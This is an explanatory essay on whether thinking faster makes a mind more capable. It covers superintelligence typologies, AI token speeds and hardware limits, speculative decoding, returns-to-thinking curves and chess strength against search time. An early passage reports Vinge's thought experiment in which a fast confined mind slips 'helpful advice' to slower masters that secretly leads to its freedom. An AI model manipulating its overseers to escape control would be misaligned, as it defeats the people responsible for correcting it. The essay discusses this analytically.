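# Does Thinking Faster Make a Mind More Capable? Serial Speed and the Quality of Reasoning

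## What a faster mind is, and two kinds of task

The speed of a mind is the rate at which it thinks. Writers on artificial intelligence often treat speed as separate from the quality of thought, because a computer program, unlike a brain, can move to faster hardware without changing what it computes. The same would be true of a whole brain emulation, a hypothetical computer model of one person's brain that is detailed enough to think as that brain does. If such a mind ran a thousand times faster, with the same knowledge and the same sequence of thoughts, it would finish sooner. Whether it would also be more capable is harder to say, partly because people mean different things by "capable".

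While drafting a paper on superintelligence, meaning intellect far beyond the best human minds, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked other people whether simply speeding up a human brain enough would make it superintelligent. He then asked the same about a dog's brain (Bostrom, 1997, *Genius dogs*).

The dog example comes from an earlier essay, Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within about thirty years. He called a mind that merely thinks fast "weak superhumanity", and illustrated it with a prisoner locked in a house with a narrow data link to the masters outside, who think a million times more slowly. Vinge argued that over a few years of the prisoner's own time, there is little doubt that the prisoner could come up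 with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. The prisoner would need no unusual ability to do this, only enough time. At that ratio, one year for the prisoner is about 32 seconds for the masters, so they would have only a minute or two to notice what was happening.

Vinge used "strong superhumanity" to mean something beyond a human-level mind that runs faster. He conceded that he could not say precisely what it would be like, so he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence was based on the weak kind, and that thinking about the strong kind would lead to better guesses about the future.

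Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has three categories where Vinge had two. *Speed superintelligence* summarises his definition of a speed superintelligence as a mind with typical human abilities that works much faster. *Quality superintelligence* describes a quality superintelligence as at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects that work together. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, notes that a collective does best on tasks that can be split into parts and worked on in parallel, and that it improves with more members or better organisation. Each form can do some things directly that the others cannot, but Bostrom held that their "indirect reach" is the same because each might in time build the others.

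Only the speed form keeps the mind itself fixed. Bostrom illustrates it in a passage that Milan reprints in *On the potential of superfast minds*. An emulation running at ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. It could watch a dropped teacup fall towards the carpet for several hours. At a million times the speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

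### Counting steps of thought

All of these figures come from one multiplication. Let r be the base rate, the number of steps of thought that the mind completes per second before anyone speeds it up. Let t be the time it spends thinking, as an ordinary clock outside measures it, and let k be the speed-up factor, which is how many times faster the same mind now runs. The number of steps it completes is then

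n = k × r × t.

A step can be defined in any way, as long as the definition stays the same before and after the speedup. Bostrom's working-day example is about right, since eight hours times a million is eight million hours, or a little over 900 years. The teacup example slightly overstates the time. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would seem like an hour and a quarter to a mind running ten thousand times faster.

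Suppose an engineer is looking for a fault in a design and completes one step of reasoning a minute. After an hour and 60 steps, she names a cause. If her mind ran ten times faster (k = 10), she could stop after the same 60 steps and name the same cause, right or wrong, in six minutes. Or she could work for the full hour and complete 600 steps. She might use the extra 540 to check the calculation or look for a rival explanation, or she might waste them repeating earlier reasoning. She could also stop somewhere in between, such as after half an hour and 300 steps.

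A faster mind that stops early gives the same answer sooner. If it carries on, its answer may change, but the identity does not show by how much or in which direction, because it counts steps without measuring their value. The identity also assumes that the mind works at a constant rate for the whole of t, without tiring or having to wait for anything. Vinge doubted that a mind could keep going without tiring. He wrote that his weakly superhuman mind "would probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time", which is tens of thousands of years of experience at the millionfold rate in his example.

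The n steps here form a single chain in which each step depends on the one before. A mind's serial speed is the number of such steps it completes per second. Throughput is the total amount of thinking done per second, including steps done side by side. Ten engineers at ordinary speed have ten times the throughput of one, but none of them finishes a chain of dependent steps any sooner. *New report*, which announced a paper called *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, makes the same distinction between the returns on speed, or "serial causal depth", and the returns on parallelism. Latency is the time from seeing a situation to having a usable response. It includes time spent waiting as well as thinking, so a tenfold rise in serial speed doesn't necessarily cut latency to a tenth.

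The difference shows up even in small tasks, such as finding a fact on the internet quickly. The guess in *Superintelligence 5* is that a person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times faster, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one. Ten times is probably too high, since web pages wouldn't load any sooner for the fast person, but the contrast seems right.

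### Accuracy-limited and deadline-limited tasks

Whether the engineer should stop at six minutes or carry on for the hour depends on how soon the diagnosis is needed. If she is reviewing a design that nobody will build until next year, only the correctness of her diagnosis matters. If the machine is overheating while she thinks, a perfect diagnosis at the end of the hour may be useless.

In an accuracy-limited task, only the quality of the answer matters, however long it takes. A deadline-limited task is one in which a late answer is worth less, or nothing. Computer engineers have long sorted their systems in much this way. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Real-Time Systems*, a non-real-time system need only return a result at some point. Late results from a soft real-time system still have some value, though the amount varies. In a hard real-time system, a late result is worse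 than none, because computing it tied up resources that other work could have used. *Real-Time Systems* places every computation on a continuum from non-real-time to hard real-time, and the same seems true of tasks in general.

Psychologists met the problem earlier, when deciding what a mental test should measure. *Are Speeded Tests Unfair?* (Stoevenbelt, Wicherts and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definitions. In a power test, everyone has enough time to finish, and the score depends on how many answers are correct. In a speed test, the items are fairly easy but too numerous for most people to finish in time, and the score is the number completed. The US Army's Beta test, an early group test from the 1910s, had parts that came close to pure speed tests. *Stephen Jay Gould's Analysis of the Army Beta Test* reports that one part gave examinees two minutes to write 90 symbols, and another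 gave them three minutes to compare 50 pairs of numbers of up to eleven digits. Almost anyone could do any one of these items, but when Gould, a biologist, gave the test to 53 Harvard undergraduates, most of them failed to finish either part.

A power test is a fair model of an accuracy-limited task, but speed tests match deadline-limited tasks less closely. A symbol written early in the two minutes earns no more than one written late, so the test mainly measures how much a person gets through in a fixed time. A driver who has to brake for a child in the road has only one response to make, and the delay before it is what matters.

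Test theorists have sometimes come close to settling by definition whether speed is part of ability, but their definitions don't help us work out what a faster mind could get done. Tijmstra and Bolsinova (2018), in *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off*, quote the psychologist Thurstone, who defined a person's ability at a kind of task as the difficulty at which there is an even chance that the person "will do the task in infinite time". On that definition a speed-up can make no difference, because if t has no limit then neither does n, whatever the value of k. An older theory in *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance* instead made speed one of three elements of intelligence, so if two people can answer the same items, the one who answers sooner is more intelligent. On that theory, any k above 1 automatically raises intelligence.

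In practice, most tests are a mixture. Stoevenbelt and colleagues call a test "speeded" when most people cannot finish it in the time allowed but the examiners still mark it for correctness. Their data came from 794 university students, who had 20 minutes for 30 multiple-choice mathematics questions, or 40 seconds a question. A score on such a test reflects both how well students reason and how many questions they reach. Tijmstra and Bolsinova argue that a test always measures ability at a certain speed. They plot the ability that three fictional test-takers show at each working speed, and the curves cross, so who does best depends on how fast the test requires everyone to work.

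A person who works faster on a test usually does worse on each item because they are hurrying. In the terms used above, k stays at 1 while the time per item falls, so they take fewer steps per item. A mind with k = 10 can answer in a tenth of the time without skipping any steps, so this trade-off isn't evidence about faster minds. Comparisons between people are no better a guide. Stoevenbelt and colleagues found that more able students also tended to get further through the test, but this could be because they need fewer steps to reach an answer rather than because they take each step more quickly.

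Outside exams, tasks usually mix the two kinds. A chess player on a clock wants to find the best move but also to save time for later moves. Even proving a theorem, which is about as purely accuracy-limited as a task can be, has a kind of deadline when a rival is working on the same theorem.

### Speed relative to an outside clock

Every deadline is set by some process other than the thinking itself, such as a falling cup or an opponent's clock, so "faster" means faster relative to such a process. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagined a virtual world whose inhabitants are software, and asked what would happen if the whole world were given more computing power, so that the inhabitants and their surroundings sped up at the same rate. He concluded that they could not tell, because their sunsets and their colleagues' replies would speed up as much as their thoughts. They would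 notice a difference only if they could see the outside world, which would appear to slow down, with its people seeming "slower (but not dumber)".

If a mind takes r steps of thought per second and its surroundings produce w events per second, it has r / w steps for each event. Speeding up the mind by a factor of k raises this to k × r / w, but speeding up the surroundings by the same factor returns it to r / w. Hutter concluded that, without an external clock that measures absolute time, a uniform speed-up has no net effect.

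The ratio changes only when one side speeds up without the other, and Hutter treats speeding up an agent as equivalent to slowing down its environment. The agent can then think more about each observation, which should lead to better decisions, though he suspected there might be a limit to what anyone can do with limited information. Speeding up the environment instead gives the agent less time to think about each observation. Hutter's example is a worker held back by very slow colleagues. If they sped up, the worker would have more information for each decision but less time to reflect on it, and could still decide better, given enough computing power to take the information in.

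The usual thought experiment assumes that a sped-up mind has exactly the same sequence of thoughts, but this is possible only while it works on a fixed problem. When it watches a changing world, each new observation arrives later in its chain of thought than it would at normal speed, so its thoughts will start to differ. Hutter asked whether the faster of two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs is more intelligent, and he left the question open. He wrote that drawing a clear boundary between speed and intelligence is "non-trivial".

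A speed-up factor therefore has to be measured against a clock, and the natural choice is ordinary time in the world outside the mind. By that clock, k = 1,000 means the mind takes a thousand times as many steps per second as it did before. How much this helps with a particular deadline depends on what sets the deadline. A falling cup takes as long to land as it did before, but a rival mind may have sped up too. If it has also sped up a thousandfold, neither mind has gained time on the other.

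## How fast AI systems think and what limits the rate

The AI researcher Ege Erdil argued in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) that comparing a processor's clock speed with the firing rate of neurons does not show that AI systems think millions of times faster than people. A processor's clock ticks more than a billion times a second, while neurons in the brain fire at most about 200 times a second, a ratio of several million. When a reader doubted that anyone makes this comparison, Erdil recalled that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of AI, had used it in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson.

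### From clock ticks to tokens

Erdil objects that a chip does nothing useful in one tick. His example is Nvidia's A100, a graphics processor (GPU) of the kind that runs most AI models. Its clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second, but fetching data from the nearest memory on the chip takes about 30 ticks, and fetching it from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. The basic operation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which combines two large tables of numbers. Because of these delays and the time needed to set up the calculation, the A100 takes about 4.5 microseconds, or about 6,300 ticks, to do even the smallest matrix multiplication. A multiplication big enough to make good use of the chip takes at least 100 microseconds.

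A language model has to do many of these multiplications in a row. Erdil assumed a model with 100 layers and two multiplications per layer, each of which needs the result of the one before. At 100 microseconds each, the 200 multiplications needed to produce one token (a word or piece of a word) take 20 milliseconds. The model can write about 50 tokens a second, and each token takes around 28 million clock ticks.

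Each multiplication takes 100 microseconds when the chip is used efficiently, but faster multiplications are possible. If each took 4.5 microseconds, the same chain would take 0.9 milliseconds and the rate would be about 1,100 tokens a second, though only very small multiplications finish that quickly on one A100. So 50 tokens a second was a reasonable figure for an economical service in 2024, but not a hard limit.

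Time per token is still a much better measure of a language model's serial speed than clock speed. Each token depends on the ones before it, so it is natural to count each token as one step.

Erdil also made the stronger claim that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of 2024 thought faster than people. He took an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations a second, about as many as Nvidia's H100 chip. A leading model of the time needed 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> operations per token, so that much computing capacity could run it at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. This part of the argument is weaker because, as one commenter pointed out, the figure for a chip counts results that a user can get out of it, while the figure for the brain is an estimate of what happens inside. No one can write 1,000 words a second. Erdil replied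 that the capabilities of neural networks are closely linked to how much computation they use. That is a good reason to consider total computation when judging how capable a system is, but total computation is a measure of throughput, and we can't tell from it how soon a chain of dependent steps will finish.

### The replies to Erdil

Some readers defended the clock comparison as a guess about future hardware. Their arguments don't affect Erdil's account of the chips that people were using. One reader calculated that a modern processor gives off about 100,000 times as much heat per unit of volume as a brain. Engineers can usually trade power for clock speed, so if they ever got the brain's computations to run on silicon, those computations might run far faster. Another reader imagined a separate multiplying circuit for each of the 175 billion connections in a large model. This would take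 roughly 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, but the commenter thought it could run one to two million times faster than the brain. Erdil answered that signals need time to cross so much silicon. On a single chip about a kilometre wide, the speed of light alone would limit the clock to around 300,000 ticks a second, and later layers still couldn't start until earlier ones finished. The commenter proposed spreading the circuits over thousands of smaller chips with optical links.

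A broader reply was that whenever people have got AI to do a task at all, it has done it "far far faster than humans". Early computers could do little except arithmetic, but they did it much faster than anyone. Erdil objected that this lumps together very different speed ratios. A person typing quickly writes about one word a second. He took 50 tokens a second to be about 20 words a second, which makes the model 20 times faster. At multiplying 32-bit numbers, a computer is at least ten billion times faster than a person.

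He also thought that the claim was close to a tautology, because people don't say that AI can do a task until it rivals the best humans at it. By his account, chess programs on home computers in 1997 could match top players, but only with orders of magnitude more time to think than the players. Most people would have called these programs worse than grandmasters, though they could equally have called them as good but much slower.

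A commenter replied that humans also improve with more time. In correspondence chess, where players can analyse each position at length, humans had stayed ahead because they looked at fewer lines of play and chose them better. That may well be right, but the original claim still fails, because a program that needs far longer than a person to reach the same standard is slower than the person. The slow stage does usually seem to be short. Another commenter noted that for decades chips improved so quickly that any program that matched people slowly would match them quickly within twenty years. Erdil accepted something similar but did not attribute it to any special serial speed in AI.

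### Why the tokens come one at a time

Given some text, a language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model can process the tokens of a user's prompt in parallel because they already exist, but it has to generate its answer one token at a time because each new token depends on the ones before it. Reasoning models, which write out working before they answer, also generate that working one token at a time.

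To produce each new token, the processor needs the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. Moving these numbers often takes longer than doing the arithmetic. Cerebras (2026), a company that sells an alternative to GPUs, explains that a GPU system keeps the weights on separate memory chips, so they must be moved to the processor repeatedly. Suppose that each token needs 100 gigabytes of weights and the memory can deliver three terabytes a second. The weights then take about 33 milliseconds to arrive, so no user can get more than 30 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic is. The processor can use each weight for many users' texts before it fetches the next one, which raises total throughput but doesn't speed up any one answer.

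Splitting the model among several chips speeds it up until the added coordination takes more time than the split saves. If eight chips each hold an eighth of the weights, each can fetch its share in about 4 milliseconds. But the chips have to combine their results after every layer, and if that takes 20 microseconds in a model with 100 layers, it adds 2 milliseconds per token. With 64 chips, fetching takes only half a millisecond, but combining the results takes longer. If it took 100 microseconds per layer, it would add 10 milliseconds, and the 64 chips would produce each token more slowly than the eight. These numbers are invented, but Cerebras also describes a point beyond which adding hardware makes a model slower.

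### Speed-ups that keep quality and speed-ups that cost it

The thought experiments about fast minds assume that the mind stays the same when it speeds up. That is true of only some ways of speeding up a language model.

Faster hardware can speed up a model without changing it. Cerebras makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory spread among 900,000 processing cores. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, is too large for one wafer, so Cerebras puts a group of consecutive layers on each of several wafers. The weights stay in place, and only intermediate results move between wafers. According to Cerebras, the weights, numerical precision and reasoning settings are the same as on OpenAI's standard service. If so, this is about as close as anyone has come to raising k, the speed-up factor, for a capable mind while keeping everything else the same.

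Speculative decoding generates tokens faster on the same hardware. A small, fast draft model writes the next few tokens, and the large model checks all of them in one pass. Checking five tokens takes little longer than producing one, because most of the time is spent fetching the large model's weights, which the processor does only once per pass. The software keeps the drafted tokens before the first one that fails, replaces that one, and starts again from there.

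The rule for accepting tokens prevents the small draft model from biasing the output towards its own choices. If the draft model gives token x probability q(x) and the large model gives it probability p(x), the software accepts a drafted x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). If it rejects x, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which p is greater than q, with probability proportional to p − q.

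Suppose that only "yes" and "no" are possible. The draft model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, and the large model gives it 0.6. The software accepts a drafted "yes" three times in four, so "yes" comes out with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. It accepts every drafted "no" (probability 0.2) and changes every rejected "yes" to "no" (0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2), so "no" comes out with probability 0.4. These are the same probabilities the large model would have produced alone.

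The same holds for any number of tokens. Token x appears as an accepted draft with probability min(p(x), q(x)) and as a replacement with probability max(0, p(x) − q(x)), and these add up to p(x). A particular answer may differ from the one the large model would have given on another occasion, but each possible answer is as likely as it would be from the large model alone.

How much time this saves depends on how often the large model accepts the drafted tokens. If it accepts each of four drafted tokens with probability 0.8, independently of the others, a pass produces on average (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>)/(1 − 0.8), or about 3.4 tokens instead of one. The speedup is smaller where the next token is hard to predict, because the large model rejects more of the draft.

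A smaller model is faster because it has fewer weights to move and often fewer layers to go through, but it is a different model and usually a worse one. One example is OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* describes as a smaller coding model that produces over 1,000 tokens a second, helped by running on Cerebras chips. Erdil pointed out that a system could produce random tokens extremely fast, so a token rate means little without some measure of quality. Still, a smaller, faster model does better than a larger one in some tasks with deadlines.

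Coarser number formats are a milder way to trade quality for speed. A weight stored in 8 bits takes half the space of one stored in 16, so a model limited by memory traffic can run up to twice as fast, but each weight is rounded more roughly. The effect on the answers may be too small to notice or it may be serious, and testing is the only way to find out.

### One model at two speeds

OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced in August that GPT-5.6 Sol would run on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times faster than the Standard service. If both figures describe the same conditions, Standard runs at about 54 tokens a second, close to the 50 that Erdil calculated in 2024 for a typical model on an older chip.

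In its announcement, OpenAI suggests uses such as finding the cause of a system failure while it is happening, but gives no test results. Cerebras has published results comparing Ultrafast with the same model on the standard service. It reports that Ultrafast was 5.6 times as fast on tasks from GDP-Val, a benchmark of professional work such as legal and engineering documents, and 6.9 times as fast on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions.

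Both factors are well below 14. Part of the gap is probably because 14 is an "up to" figure, and an agent also spends time on things other than writing tokens, such as running code. Even if the tokens came 14 times faster, the overall speed-up would be about 5.6 if these other activities took about 12 per cent of the original time.

Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) also claims that quality on GDP-Val did not fall. We should expect that if the weights and precision are the same, but the test adds little support because Cerebras describes the tasks as a "quality-matched" sample. If it chose tasks on which the two services did equally well, it was bound to find equal quality. Cerebras also reports that Ultrafast took 11 hours and 11 minutes on all 2,500 exam questions, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. Since these are different models, the comparison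 can't separate the effect of the hardware from the effect of how much each model writes. All of these tests come from Cerebras, which sells the chips.

Digital Today reports that the benchmarking group Artificial Analysis independently measured another model, Kimi K2.6, at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware, 23 times the median among services that offer it. Cerebras gets part of this speed from speculative decoding, according to VentureBeat. Given a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the Cerebras service took 5.6 seconds to finish a 500-token answer, against 163.7 seconds on Kimi's official service. At 981 tokens a second, the answer would take about half a second to generate, so the rest of the 5.6 seconds was presumably spent reading the prompt and reasoning.

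Customers can also pay for smaller increases in speed. OpenAI's *Fast mode* runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the standard speed for twice the price per token. OpenAI has since extended Ultrafast to newer models, including GPT-6 Astra.

### Why there is no single ratio to human speed

Fast typists write about one word a second, while people speak two or three words a second and silently read about four. The table compares these rough figures with the writing speed of GPT-5.6 Sol, using Erdil's conversion of 50 tokens to 20 words. A more common conversion, four tokens to three words, would nearly double every ratio.

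| Human activity | Words per second | Standard (about 54 tokens a second) | Ultrafast (750 tokens a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 1 | 22 times faster | 300 times faster |
| Speaking | 2.5 | 9 times faster | 120 times faster |
| Silent reading | 4 | 5 times faster | 75 times faster |

A model that can write hundreds of times faster than a person can still be ten times slower to react if it has to reason first. A person can press a button about a quarter of a second after a light comes on. In that time the model writes about 13 tokens at the standard rate, or nearly 190 in Ultrafast mode. If it needs 2,000 tokens of reasoning before it responds, it takes 37 seconds at the standard rate and 2.7 seconds in Ultrafast mode.

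One of Erdil's commenters suggested comparing the speed of people and AI on the harder of the tasks that both can do, and estimated that the language models of 2024 were ten to a hundred times faster. Erdil replied that by this reasoning a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4, which he considered an unhelpful way to talk. The commenter agreed about the calculator but didn't see it as a problem. The commenter's view seems better, as long as each ratio is given with the tasks it applies to. Speeds can't be compared on a task that only one side can do, and a ratio for writing emails is little guide to speed at research. Erdil was mainly worried about this kind of extrapolation, because people were using the supposed speed of AI to argue that it would accelerate history.

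Token rates are an unreliable measure of relative thinking speed, even between two AI models, because the amount of thought per token varies. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra got stronger results in several evaluations with substantially fewer output tokens. At the same token rate, a model that needs half as many tokens to reach the same answer will finish in half the time. The ratio k is straightforward only when a model is compared with itself at different speeds. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a token is the same step at either speed, and k can be as high as 14.

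## What more thinking buys when only accuracy counts

A language model that runs 14 times faster can take 14 times as many steps of thought in the same time. How much its answer improves depends on its returns curve, Q(n), which gives the quality of the answer after n steps. Speeding up a mind by a factor of k moves it along the same curve from Q(r × t) to Q(k × r × t), where r is its original number of steps per unit of time and t is the time it spends thinking. In an accuracy-limited task, the difference between these two values is the entire benefit of the extra speed.

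### Answers that improve with time

Computer scientists drew curves of this kind for robots in the 1980s. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, imagined a robot that has to recognise objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly. But people behind a partition put objects on the belt at irregular intervals, so the robot may have plenty of time for one object and very little for the next. A program that produces an answer only when it has finished would often run out of time before producing one.

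Dean and Boddy proposed using procedures they named anytime algorithms. A robot can stop one at any moment and still get an answer, which improves predictably the longer the algorithm runs. The robot can also pause it and resume later with almost no overhead. A simple example is finding the square root of 2 by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. The root lies between 1 and 2. The square of 1.5 is 2.25, which is too big, so the root lies between 1 and 1.5. Testing the midpoint of the new range halves it again. Ten steps narrow the range to less than a thousandth, and twenty to less than a millionth.

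A graph of an algorithm's quality against its running time is its performance profile, which is a returns curve with time in place of steps. Dean and Boddy described several shapes, and a tenfold speed-up has a different value for each:

| Shape of the profile | Value of a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|
| One-shot: worth nothing until the procedure finishes, then worth its full value | Decisive if the mind had between a tenth of the time it needed and all of it, otherwise none |
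| Linear without limit | Ten times the value |
| Linear up to a bound | Up to ten times the value, but none for a mind already at the bound |
| Diminishing returns: each extra second adds no more than the one before | At most ten times the value, and usually much less |

Most of the curves measured below show diminishing returns, which makes speed look less useful than it would be to a mind with many problems to solve. Dean and Boddy showed that a robot with several decisions to make should always work on whichever one would improve most with a little more thought. A faster mind could do the same, moving to a new problem when the curve for the old one flattens. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys ways of controlling systems made of several anytime algorithms, for problems where finding the best answer would take too much computing or cost more than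 it was worth.

The analysis of the robot assumes that more thinking never makes an answer worse. This is often true, but the exceptions matter when speed has to compensate for poor reasoning.

### Adding up noisy evidence

One returns curve follows from a few simple assumptions. Suppose a mind must choose between two explanations, A and B, which seem equally likely at first. Each step of thought produces one piece of evidence, a number drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of d if A is true, or −d if B is true. The number therefore tends to be positive if A is true and negative if B is. If d = 0.1, one piece of evidence points the right way only 54 per cent of the time.

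After n steps, the mind adds up the evidence and chooses A if the total is positive. Suppose that A is true. The average total is then n × d. The errors in different steps are independent, so their variances add up to n, and the standard deviation of the total is √n. The average total is therefore n × d / √n, or d√n, standard deviations above zero. The chance that the actual total is positive, so that the mind chooses correctly, is

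Q(n) = Φ(d√n),

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above its mean. With d = 0.1, the curve runs as follows.

| Steps of thought | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 25 | 69% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 400 | 98% |
| 900 | 99.9% |

Going from 100 steps to 400 adds about 14 percentage points to accuracy, while the next 500 steps add only about 2. How much a speed-up helps therefore depends heavily on how many steps the mind already had time for. Running a thousand times faster would take a mind that had time for only one step from little better than guessing to near certainty, but it would add almost nothing for a mind that already had time for 900.

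The formula also lets us compare gains in speed with gains in quality. Because d multiplies √n, running four times faster helps as much as making every step twice as informative, and running a thousand times faster helps as much as making every step about 32 times as informative. This is close to the best case for speed, since enough extra steps can match any gain in quality.

Economists and psychologists often use a continuous version of this model, in which evidence drifts towards the right answer while random noise pushes it about. *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (Gonçalves, 2024) measures how simple a problem is by the ratio of drift to noise, which corresponds to d. If everyone had to stop at the same time, accuracy would follow the formula above. In Gonçalves's model, though, each moment of thought carries a penalty, and the decision-maker chooses when to stop. He found that people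 should decide quickly on very simple problems, because the answer soon becomes clear, and also on very complex ones, because thinking for longer wouldn't be worth the penalty. They should spend the most time on problems in between.

Gonçalves also found that more able people always choose better, but are faster than others on simple problems and slower on very complex ones. Something similar should be true of a faster mind if it weighs the benefit of more thinking against the time it takes on the outside clock. It would finish easy problems sooner. It might spend longer than before, even by the outside clock, on a problem it would once have abandoned almost immediately, because it could now make enough progress to justify the effort.

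All of this holds only if the evidence comes from inside the mind, for example from searching memory, redoing a calculation or imagining what would happen if a given answer were true. A doctor who needs another blood test to decide between two diagnoses won't get the result any sooner by thinking faster.

The steps also have to be independent. A mind that relies on the same mistaken premise in every step cannot average the mistake away. If the pieces of evidence all have a correlation of ρ with one another, accuracy never rises above Φ(d/√ρ), however many steps the mind takes. With d = 0.1 and a correlation of 0.01, this ceiling is 84 per cent, which a mind with independent evidence would reach in 100 steps.

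### Chains of reasoning

Many problems need a chain of conclusions, each depending on the one before. Prystawski and Goodman, in *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, studied how people work through such chains when they have to hurry. They showed participants a machine with five lights in a row, where each light either always matched its neighbour or was always the opposite. Once participants had learned how neighbouring lights were related, they had to predict one light from another up to four links away. Of the 162 participants, half had five seconds for each prediction and half had no time limit.

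When people were hurried, their accuracy fell at every distance between lights, including between neighbours. Prystawski and Goodman had expected them to cope with neighbouring lights but to guess when the lights were further apart. The result fits the idea that people under pressure still go through every link but make more mistakes at each one. Prystawski and Goodman also trained small language models on the same task and took each intermediate answer from an early layer, so that each link took less computation. They proposed this as a model of what hurried people do.

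The time limit cut the typical response time only from 3.5 seconds to 2.5, but for lights two or more links apart, the odds of a correct answer were about four times higher without the limit. Part of this difference is artificial, because the experimenters counted any answer that took more than five seconds as wrong.

In this task two mistakes cancel out, since each one turns "on" into "off" or the reverse. If the chance of a mistake at each link is p, the chance of a correct answer after m links is (1 + (1 − 2p)<sup>m</sup>)/2. Suppose a mind spends 100 steps on each link, with d = 0.1. By the formula for noisy evidence, it gets each link right 84 per cent of the time, but it gets the end of a four-link chain right only 61 per cent of the time. If it runs four times faster and spends 400 steps on each link, it gets 98 per cent of links and 92 per cent of chains right. The same speed-up adds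 14 percentage points for a single link and 31 for the chain. Long chains can therefore benefit from extra thinking well after the gains on each link have started to shrink.

### Why chess strength grows with the logarithm of time

Chess programs provide some of the best measurements of how performance changes with thinking time. A program can play thousands of games against a copy of itself that differs only in how long it has to think.

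Players' strength is measured in Elo points. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the Elo formula predicts that the stronger player's average score per game, counting a draw as half a win, will be

E = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>).

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 per cent, and a lead of 400 points gives 91 per cent.

An engine chooses a move by looking ahead through possible moves and replies, and the number of positions multiplies with each move, or "ply". *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives an example in which each player always has ten possible moves. Looking four plies ahead then means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means checking a million, so a hundred times as much thinking adds only two plies. In general, search depth grows with the logarithm of the number of positions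 checked.

If every ply added the same number of rating points, strength would also grow with the logarithm of thinking time, so each doubling of time would add a constant amount. The computer scientist Ken Thompson found something like this in early experiments with his chess machine Belle. According to *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012), an extra ply was worth about 200 points on average.

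Modern engines follow this rule only roughly. In *Doubling of time control*, fastgm, a member of a computer chess forum, played the engine Komodo 9.3 against itself in eight matches of 3,000 games each, giving one side twice as much time as the other. The shortest games allowed about 0.2 seconds a move and the longest about 50 seconds. The fastest and slowest versions never played each other, so the last two columns of the table come from adding up the gains and applying the Elo formula.

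| Thinking time | Points from the latest doubling | Total gain in points | Expected score against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 144 | 144 | 70% |
| 4 times | 133 | 277 | 83% |
| 8 times | 112 | 389 | 90% |
| 16 times | 101 | 490 | 94% |
| 32 times | 93 | 583 | 97% |
| 64 times | 73 | 656 | 98% |
| 128 times | 59 | 715 | 98% |
| 256 times | 51 | 766 | 99% |

Each doubling of thinking time let Komodo search about 1.8 plies deeper, in short and long games alike. But as the games got longer, the value of each extra ply to its play fell from about 80 points to less than 30.

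Searching further helps an engine only if it leads to a better move. The forum thread *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* points out that an engine has fewer chances to switch to a different move as a search goes on, and that an engine already close to perfect play has little left to gain in any game. Draws also limit the gain. If good enough play by both sides always leads to a draw, as most experts believe, even a perfect player can't score much more than half the points against an opponent who rarely makes a serious mistake.

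### What a thousandfold speed-up is worth in chess

A thousandfold speed-up is about ten doublings, two more than fastgm measured. On average, each doubling added about 14 per cent fewer points than the one before. If this continued, ten doublings would add about 850 points, and the faster copy of Komodo would score 99 per cent against the original.

The same thousandfold speed-up would help far less if the original engine already had 50 seconds a move. If the gains kept shrinking at the same rate, ten more doublings would add about 250 points, for an expected score of about 80 per cent. A curve another forum member fitted to fastgm's results levels off sooner, leaving less than 100 points to gain and a score of at most 64 per cent. Both figures are extrapolations, and the second depends partly on a ceiling the forum member estimated from the same eight matches.

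In a more recent experiment, described in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small neural network to play chess and tested it directly across a thousandfold range of search. The network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and the search explores what might follow. The program might first favour a move that wins a pawn, then find that the opponent has a dangerous reply and switch to a safer move.

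Without search, the network had a rating of 1,658. Its rating rose to 2,456 with 100 searches a move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000, and 3,251 with 100,000. The thousandfold increase from 100 searches to 100,000 added 795 points, which again implies a score of 99 per cent. But the first tenfold increase added 469 of these points, and the last added only 137.

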